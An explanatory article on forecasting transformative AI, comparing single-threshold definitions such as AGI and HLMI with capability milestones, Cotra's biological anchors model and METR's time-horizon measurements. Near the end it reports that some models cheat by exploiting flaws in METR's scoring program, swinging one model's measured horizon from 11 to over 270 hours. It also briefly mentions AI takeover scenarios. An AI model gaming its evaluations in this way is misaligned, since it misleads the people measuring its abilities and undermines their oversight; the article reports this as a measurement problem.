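# Forecasting transformative AI by a single threshold or by specific capabilities

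## What a date for transformative AI can refer to

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that affects society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Governments, investors and AI companies want to know when it will arrive. Surveys of researchers, forecasting websites and mathematical models give dates that are decades apart. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about the technology, but much of it comes from people forecasting different things.

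Forecasters frame the question in two main ways. Many use the threshold framing, asking when AI will cross a general threshold, a single milestone that stands for the arrival of advanced AI as a whole. The most common choice is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. In the capability framing, forecasters ask when AI will be able to do each of several particular things, such as install the electrical wiring in a new house. One survey can include both kinds of question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that covered 39 specific tasks, including house wiring, and two general thresholds.

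For each question in that survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the headline date. The averaged curve can still show a fair chance of a much earlier arrival. For one of the general thresholds, it stood at 10% by 2027 and reached 50% in 2047.

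### The general thresholds

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technology could set off arms races. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that his colleague Shane Legg suggested it to him around 2002 as a book title. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, traces the term's popularity to researchers who felt that their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess.

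OpenAI's charter defines AGI, in a much-quoted phrase, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the charter as new in April of that year.) The systems have to work largely on their own and do better than people, not just match them. "Economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing as well as programming, but the charter doesn't specify which work qualifies or how much of it counts as "most".

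Definitions of AGI have since lost their connection with the physical world, as machines kept struggling to handle physical objects, Mitchell told Scientific American. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI has loosened its own wording too. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and *Our principles*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone without defining the term. A date for AGI therefore means little unless the forecaster says which definition it uses.

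Survey researchers needed something firmer. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, wanted to capture the popular notion of "human-level AI" in a form that respondents could attach probabilities to, and settled on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI): the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a very high bar. A single task that people still do better, or for less money, is enough to hold it off. (In the survey behind the 2024 paper, respondents could ignore the cases where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury.)

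Other surveys have used the initials HLMI for less demanding thresholds. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey in which HLMI meant machines that could together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. As Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2017, a less demanding definition should produce an earlier date, other things being equal, so two HLMI forecasts can differ by years even if the forecasters agree about how AI will progress.

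The same group also asks about full automation of labor, which is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. The gap is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for it.

The definition of transformative AI is of another sort, because it turns on what happens to society. It comes from Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who was explaining a charitable funder's interest in AI and wanted a term for the potential size of the impact. He gave the rough version, the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and then a more detailed one that AI can satisfy in any of these ways:

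- AI can do everything human scientists would need to do, unaided, to develop some technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- AI can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its center, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

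Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be more inclusive than AGI or HLMI. A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up science enough to qualify, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. Transformative AI could therefore come before AGI, or after it if AGI existed for years without changing the world much.

The definition's inclusiveness makes it vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. The funder, Open Philanthropy, later reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". Karnofsky conceded that neither of his versions strictly implies the other, because the item about jobs concerns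 what AI is able to do, and a system could meet it before anyone had lost work. The rough definition also leaves the date unclear. If a company builds a system in 2030 and that system takes fifteen years to remake the economy, the definition does not settle whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or in 2045.

### Ability, deployment and effect

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, separates three stages that a date can refer to. Capability existence is when an AI system first has the ability in question, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment is when the ability is part of widely used products or workflows but has not yet had broad effects. The onset of societal transformation is when AI begins to shift large-scale measures such as productivity,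 employment or the balance of power between states.

In one example, a researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Suppose that in 2030 a company's internal tests show a system doing most office work as well as the staff. Over the following years, customers buy access, regulators decide what the system may sign off on, and firms slowly reorganize around it. The effect appears in employment statistics in 2045. Both predictions are then correct, because the researcher and the economist were dating different stages of the same process.

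The economist and the researcher might still disagree about the technology itself. If she says 2045 because she thinks the ability will not exist until 2043, distinguishing the stages does not resolve their disagreement. One can't tell from the two dates alone whether this is the case, and has to ask what each person expects to see in 2030. The length of the gap between the stages is also unsettled. Some writers hold that the date depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into products, workplaces and institutions, rather than on any milestone of ability.

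The survey terms belong at the beginning of this sequence, or arguably before it. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They counted any of the 39 tasks as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to, so a task could count as feasible even if no existing system did it.

In their summary, Sarma and colleagues wrongly describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A reader who trusted the summary would take 2116 for a forecast of when machines will have taken over every job, but the question was about what machines could do. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, which Grace and colleagues list among the possible reasons for the late date. A later chapter also wrongly attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which covers most professions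 at the level of a typical person, to results from a survey that asked about every task. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of the text, with people directing and checking it.

### One milestone or many, an event or a scale

The threshold and capability framings both use thresholds. A capability milestone is a specified ability with a stated test, and that test is a threshold, just as the definition of HLMI is. For example, if a robot wires a one-room cabin in a month and an electrician has to rescue it twice, somebody has to decide whether that counts as being able to wire a house. The framings differ in how many milestones they use and how much each one represents. The threshold framing uses a single milestone to represent AI as a whole, while the capability framing uses many, each representing only one ability, such as house wiring.

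People who forecast by a single threshold and people who forecast by specific capabilities can both ask about either a yes-or-no event or a graded measure. The yes-or-no entries below follow questions from the surveys, and the graded entries are those questions with the cut-off removed.

| | Yes-or-no event | Graded measure |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | The percentage of those tasks that machines do better |
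| **Specific** | After 20 minutes of play, an AI beats novices at half of a set of Atari video games | The percentage of those games at which it beats them |

A graded measure shows progress long before the cut-off is reached and avoids arguments over whether 89% is close enough, but it doesn't give a single date. A general measure also needs a way to combine different abilities, which is a difficulty for graded scales such as the six levels that Google DeepMind researchers have proposed.

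People who object to AGI dates often treat these two choices as one. In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, Altman said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". He was objecting to AGI as a yes-or-no event, which still allows for a general idea of AGI. Someone who thinks AI's abilities are too uneven for one label objects to the general idea instead, and may accept a yes-or-no question about each skill.

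### Resolution criteria

A yes-or-no forecast can be judged right or wrong only if people agree on what would count. Resolution criteria are the written conditions for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. For the question "Will a robot wire a new house before 2035?", the criteria might require that the house be at least 100 square meters, that no human handle the tools, that the work pass the local building inspector's first visit, and that a record of the job be published by December 31, 2034. Two people who disagree about whether robots can "really" do an electrician's work could then look at the record and agree on the answer.

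They might also agree that it was not quite what they had been arguing about. A company could meet every condition with a house it had designed around its robot, even if no ordinary builder had any use for the machine. The problem is worse for general thresholds, because "reaching AGI" has to be narrowed a great deal before anyone can check it. Sarma and colleagues make this point about forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probability estimates. These platforms need criteria that a judge can verify, so their definitions are narrower than most ideas of AGI. Narrower targets are easier to hit, so the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

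The criteria for resolving a forecasting question can push its date later, since they usually require public evidence. If a company has a system that would meet the criteria but keeps it private, the question stays open even though the ability already exists.

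## The case for forecasting one general threshold

Most people who forecast AGI know that the term is loose and that any resolution criteria will leave out some of what they care about. They still forecast it because they think general ability is what would change the world, and that even a rough date is worth having.

### Generality as the thing to forecast

Benjamin Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026, that AI remains a tool if it can do less than people can. Electricity and computers made workers more productive, but economic growth stayed at about 2% a year. An AI that could do almost everything a person can do would be more like adding workers, and Todd thinks it could raise the growth rate itself, partly because it could also do AI research. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects a change of that size. She told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there is a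 "pretty good chance" the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. She named AI "automating all intellectual activity" as the cause.

A list of separate abilities can miss whether an AI can learn new kinds of work. Suppose that 39 companies each build a system for one of the 39 tasks in the survey of AI researchers. Together, the systems would cover the whole list, but a fortieth task would require another new system. An AI that could learn unfamiliar work the way a new employee does might fail several of the 39 tasks and still matter far more.

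*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), includes this in its definition. It rates a system by how many kinds of non-physical task it can do, including learning new skills, and how well it does them. A "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of these tasks, and an "expert" AGI matches the 90th. The comparison is with skilled adults because, as Todd says, employers don't hire people at random.

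Todd concedes that generality and performance both come in degrees and that any cut-off is arbitrary, though he thinks the human level is the natural place for one. Karnofsky allowed that a system might transform society without being very general. A forecaster who watched only for AGI could miss such a system.

### One date for people who have to plan

Open Philanthropy needed a date for human-level AI to decide how to spend its money, so it asked Cotra, then one of its senior researchers, to estimate one. In *Biological Anchors*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expected her answer to affect millions of dollars in funding. A funder has to choose between research that might produce benefits in five years and research that might take thirty, and it can't make that choice using separate dates for house wiring and video games. Karnofsky gives a similar reason in Cold Takes'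 *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which is about AI that could automate all the human work needed to advance science and technology. He argues that the sooner such AI might come, the more it matters to think now about how to handle it.

A shared milestone also lets people compare forecasts. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* puts forecasts from 15 people and organizations on one chart, running from 2023 to April 2026. The milestone is when machines can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. Without a common question, nobody could tell whether two forecasters disagreed or whether one had changed their mind. FutureSearch admits that for some of them the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch", so small differences between dates on the chart may mean nothing.

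Google DeepMind's safety plan shows how an organization can use a threshold without knowing exactly when it will be reached. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) addresses "Exceptional AGI", the fourth level on the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed. A system at this level matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan therefore covers AI agents and some forms of self-improvement, but leaves the new risks that superintelligence might bring for later work.

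Shah and colleagues turn to timelines only after this. They are highly uncertain but find it "plausible" that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030, so they conclude that their approach should be "anytime", meaning that the company could put the safeguards in place quickly if it had to. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit how developers already train models, and give less weight to methods with stronger theoretical guarantees that might not be ready in time.

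The plan depends only on an early arrival being possible, so a vague date is enough. The wording is also loose, because the sentence about 2030 refers to "powerful AI systems" rather than Exceptional AGI. For misuse, where the company has to decide whether a particular model needs safeguards, Shah and colleagues instead use thresholds for specific dangerous abilities.

### Vagueness at a distance

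In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared heading for AGI with driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The name is vague, but that becomes a serious problem only near the destination. Someone driving from Chicago can go most of the way before it matters whether the address is in Oakland or San Jose.

The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose AI will meet the various definitions of AGI over a span of ten years. If a forecaster expects this to happen in the second half of the century, the choice of definition hardly affects what to do now, but it affects nearly every current decision if the first definition will be met in two years and the last in twelve.

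In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that this argument once held but thinks it no longer does. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, AI systems did things like detect credit card fraud, and it was useful to have a term for something much more general. She says that today's best systems exceed some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. Serious people announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away.

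Toner suggests "superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than people in most or all ways, for anyone who still wants a distant milestone. Superintelligence is just as fuzzy, but current systems are further from it, so Irving's point about distance would still apply.

However, definitions are not always interchangeable, even for distant milestones. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor to be far off, but their dates for the two were 69 years apart.

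### From a threshold to a date: the biological anchors method

Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy forecast when AI would reach a general threshold by estimating how much computing power that would take. Her threshold was a "transformative model", a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI if many copies of it were running. In the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (AXRP, 2021), she gave a more measurable version, in which the economy grows about ten times faster than it does now and doubles about every two and a half years.

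She then replaced the question of when such a model would exist with the question of when an AI project could afford the computing power to train it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report, explains why she chose computing power. Many algorithms had worked well only once researchers had enough computing power to run them, and it can be measured in a standard unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

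Cotra first estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she asked how much computation it had taken to "train" one. She counted this in six ways, the "biological anchors", and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
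|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like processing, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-like processing, with feedback after about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
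| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-like processing, with feedback after about 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. The genome and neural network anchors multiply three quantities:

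training computation = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. Cotra set the operations per subjective second at roughly the brain's rate. The middle quantity, the "effective horizon length", is how long a model has to work before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. That might be the time it takes to read a sentence and answer a true-or-false question about it, but it could be years for a skill like running a company. Cotra estimated the number of data points from measured relationships between the amount of data a model needs and its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. She considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, and it varies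 by a factor of a billion across the three neural network anchors.

Her next step was to project what a project could afford, using three trends:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.
- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and level off once it had fallen a millionfold.
- Spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

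For each year, Cotra then estimated how likely it was under each anchor that a project could afford the training, and took a weighted average of the results. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She gave her median as 2050, a round number, to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to post the key graphs on social media.

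The definition of the threshold had little influence on these dates. In its guide, Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. This supports Irving, since transformative AI was far enough away in 2020 that its exact definition did not matter. It also means that Cotra's model forecast when a certain amount of computing power would be available, and the forecast relied on the assumption that an AI system trained with that much would have the expected effect on the world.

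### Later revisions, and what they share

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) revised her forecast to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One of her main reasons was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough. She also cited faster progress than she had expected.

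In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a new version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with growth rates that Epoch AI had measured since 2020 and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which recounts these revisions, attributes most of the original error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 200%. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and her estimate rested largely on one study of image recognition.

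The forecasts assumed that effective computing power, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Getting from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor would take about 21 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 11 at 10.7-fold. One wrong input can put the result off by decades, even if the anchors were chosen carefully. Astral Codex Ten calls it impressive that the corrected model gives 2030, close to what many forecasters now expect. That agreement is weak evidence, because nobody yet knows whether those forecasters are right.

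Defenders of the threshold framing put more weight on the direction of the revisions. Sarma and colleagues found that estimates had moved earlier in surveys, on forecasting platforms and in models based on computing power. The shift held across definitions, including HLMI, full automation of labor and Metaculus's criteria, even where those criteria include robotics. Toner reports the same shift, although she objects to the word AGI. She recalls, in the first post on her Substack newsletter, a 2016 essay that took 8,500 words to argue for a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Someone who can't decide which definition is right can still conclude that there is less time to prepare than it seemed.

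This could mislead because a forecast can move earlier when the forecaster adopts a less demanding definition, as Cotra's update shows. But that can't be the whole explanation, because dates also moved earlier in the researcher survey, where the definitions stayed the same. A more serious worry is that the methods are less independent than they look. The people who answer surveys, bet on forecasting platforms and build models all see the same new AI systems and read each other's forecasts, so a year of impressive AI progress can shift all their forecasts at once.

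The direction of the revisions has also reversed. On FutureSearch's chart, most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved them later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Metaculus community. Only Todd moved his earlier that year. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. The long-run shift is still clear, but a planner who reacted to each year's revisions would have reversed their plans twice.

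### Whether the word has to mean one thing

Critics of the threshold framing reply that there is no single threshold to forecast. Toner imagines three people who all say "AGI". One means OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions. If they are right, more careful wording won't be enough to get people to agree on one definition.

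Todd answers that the best-known definitions are demanding but still count as definitions. He cites OpenAI's charter, the 50th-percentile standard of Morris and colleagues, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's standard of being at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He also cites a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others that compares AI with people on ten cognitive abilities, on which GPT-5 scored 57% against a human level of 100%. By his reading, no AI system had met any of the four as of early 2026. On this view, the people who announced that AGI had arrived were using the word for something easier to achieve.

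A demanding definition can also be simple to apply. A commenter on the forum post *AGI is Here* proposed that if a typical person can do some task on a computer and an AI can't, that AI is not general, so one counterexample is enough to rule it out. But the discussion also showed that many other definitions are in use. Todd's reply therefore helps a forecaster who states a definition and keeps to it much more than it helps a reader who finds five AGI dates from five people. Todd himself says it would be ideal to stop saying "AGI" and use more precise terms.

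The threshold framing doesn't depend on that word. Cotra tries to avoid it, and in January 2026 she proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a different general threshold in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI would reach this threshold when AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power plants, mine quartz and manufacture chips. She thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The milestone is vivid, and it bears on her concern about whether AI could take over the world, because AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. She still expects a period when people do a few scattered tasks and nobody can be sure whether the AI could manage without them.

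Other people can also make a vague threshold more precise after a forecaster has used it. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* rewrote the prediction so that events could prove it true or false. Redwood Research gave the rewritten prediction around a 6% chance of coming true. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished the company had also predicted what AI would be able to do before then.

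## The case for forecasting specific capabilities

People who favor forecasting specific capabilities mainly want intermediate predictions, like the ones Redwood Research wanted from Anthropic. They think different abilities will matter at different times and for different reasons, so a single date for AGI leaves out most of what people need to know.

### Abilities that matter before AGI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang advise governments to watch three AI capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. They think policy should depend on progress in these areas rather than on whether AI has crossed "an unspecified threshold for AGI".

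People who favor forecasting specific capabilities argue mainly that AI's abilities are uneven. In 2024, AI models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". AI might automate large parts of the economy before it can fold clothes, so there may be no clear point at which it becomes AGI. It could also become dangerous before it meets a given definition of AGI. For example, an AI might be able to guide an amateur through making a lethal virus but be unable to drive a car. If a government was waiting for AGI before it acted, and its definition included driving, it would not act on this danger.

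Hendrycks and colleagues connect each ability to a particular kind of harm, and none of their arguments depends on AI being good at everything. The cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 despite having limited expertise, and an AI with an expert's knowledge of virology could help a similar group do far worse. Operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known software flaws unfixed for years, so an AI that is good at finding flaws would help attackers more than defenders. Autonomous AI research could speed up AI development, and if it did so tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

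Fully autonomous AI research is much broader than the other two abilities, because an AI would have to choose research questions, write code, run experiments and judge which results to trust. Cotra's 2022 update used almost the same milestone as a general threshold. Like Toner, Hendrycks and colleagues would keep the term "superintelligence", so they object to AGI as a milestone but not to every general threshold.

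### The order in which abilities arrive

The order in which AI gains specific capabilities, and the time between them, can matter more for planning than the date of AGI. Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI in 2035. The first expects AI to be able to break into most computer systems by 2028, but not to fix their security flaws reliably until 2033. The second expects AI to be able to fix the flaws first. Hospitals and power companies would face five dangerous years under the first forecast and none under the second.

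Very demanding thresholds such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are especially unhelpful for this kind of planning. By the time machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, most of what governments want to prepare for will probably have happened.

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a method for choosing which abilities to watch. Experts would name the milestones that lead to some major development, then together build a causal graph with arrows showing which milestones depend on which. A milestone that many others depend on can serve as an early warning, so Cremer and Whittlestone call these milestones "canaries", after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air. They illustrated the method with two outcomes, harm from language models and progress toward high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

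For example, experts might agree that an AI needs lasting memory to manage a long project, look after a client or learn a new job. A breakthrough in memory would then matter more than another record score on a math exam, because it could make several abilities possible at once.

The experts could be wrong about which capabilities depend on which others, though. Programs came to play chess well by searching through possible moves, although chess had once seemed to require general reasoning. A graph that made general reasoning a prerequisite for chess would have led people to expect strong chess programs later than they came, and to take them as evidence of general reasoning.

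### What makes a good milestone

Chess was a poor milestone because people used it as a proxy for thinking. Using the bar exam as a proxy for practicing law has a similar problem. A person who passes it probably has many of the other skills lawyers need, but GPT-4 could pass it without reliable reasoning or a lasting memory. A good milestone should therefore measure the ability people care about as directly as possible. It should also be clear enough to judge and connected to something important, such as an economic effect or a danger.

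A milestone should also be hard to meet trivially. A program called Racter arguably met the milestone "an AI writes a published book" in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. The book was 120 pages of mostly nonsensical prose and poetry, and people were interested in it only because a computer had written it. An AI could likewise "contribute to an open-source software project without supervision" by correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions.

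A better software milestone would have an AI try to fix a random sample of the problems that users have reported in a fixed set of public projects. The score would be the percentage of its fixes that the projects' maintainers accepted. Fixing these problems is real work, and a few lucky successes would hardly affect the score.

But once AI can fix the easy problems, people will use it to do so, leaving only the harder ones. An AI could then improve every year while its score stayed the same. Researchers could avoid this by reusing today's problems every year, but the solutions might end up in an AI's training data, and the maintainers would no longer be there to judge new fixes. A fixed test is easier to score and to compare from year to year, though it is less relevant than real work.

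### From an ability to a date

The research nonprofit METR uses a fixed set of tests to estimate each AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its work shows how to forecast a specific ability. The forecaster chooses the ability, fixes the test and the success rate, fits a trend to past results, extends the trend, and later checks whether the predicted event has happened.

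In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) chose to forecast when AI could do software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. A new employee often becomes useful after about a month, so an AI that could handle tasks of that length might also learn the background knowledge a job requires. They also cited AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to beat most experts at a month's work could write large applications, found startups and make scientific discoveries. However, Ngo was referring to most cognitive tasks, and Kwa and colleagues stress that their forecast covers only software and research.

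Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. The easiest took people a few seconds, such as picking out a certain type of file from its name. One of the longest, making a program for testing financial trades run much faster, took eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. For most tasks, the researchers set the length by averaging the times of the people who succeeded. They then had each AI model attempt each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

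To turn those scores into a time horizon, they fitted a curve for each model:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works, and the AI is usually several times faster than a person when it succeeds. A model's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with its latest measurements, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

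Kwa and colleagues then plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. The horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. In the fitted trend, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about mid-2029, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued instead, it would probably get there in 2027 or even late 2026.

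Anyone can update the calculation with a newer model. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Going from there to a work month of 167 hours takes log₂(167 ÷ 12), or about 3.8, doublings. Multiplying this by the doubling time gives the projected time to reach a one-month horizon.

The time horizon could keep doubling every 207 days, as in the original trend, but it may be growing faster. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) gives a doubling time of about four months as a possible rate for 2024. New estimates that METR published in January 2026, using 228 tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days (METR, 2026). Starting from Opus 4.6, the time horizon would reach one work month in spring 2028 at the 207-day rate, spring 2027 at the four-month rate, or early 2027 at the 89-day rate.

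The success rate matters about as much. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which is 7.2 doublings short of a work month. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon had doubled at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, so the same doubling times are a reasonable guide.

METR released new measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, a work month is 2.1 doublings away.

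| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours at 50% | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 70 minutes at 80% | 7.2 | November 2027 | June 2028 | February 2030 |
| GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours at 50% | 2.1 | March 2027 | May 2027 | November 2027 |

The Information's report also puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. Extrapolating from Astra at that rate would give April 2027. The two models' 50% horizons imply a doubling time of about four months between February and September, so both models give the same date in the four-month column. However, the figure for Astra is a round number reported third-hand, and a twofold error would move the date by one doubling time.

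The last step, checking whether the event has happened, would be expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. Timing four people on each of 20 month-long tasks would take 13,360 hours of skilled work, more than five times what the whole original study used. Without those timings, the forecast depends on someone's estimate of how long the tasks would take. METR already relies heavily on estimates for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five.

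### How far to trust the trend

Forecasters would most like to start from the newest models, but these are also the hardest to measure. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and it had few that were too hard for Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would reach one work month in July 2026 starting from the upper end, or in October 2027 starting from the lower end. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

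Measured progress also depends on the success rate chosen. Lee points out that the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6, 12 hours, was twice that of GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. But in Metavert's copy of the data, the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes, so someone who needed a more reliable AI would have seen almost no change.

METR also has to decide what counts as success. Some models cheat by exploiting flaws in the scoring program, so reviewers check suspicious runs and may rescore them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The higher figure would mean AI had already passed the one-month milestone, while the lower would leave it almost four doublings away.

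The choice of tasks affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the faster trend to these revised estimates, and thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

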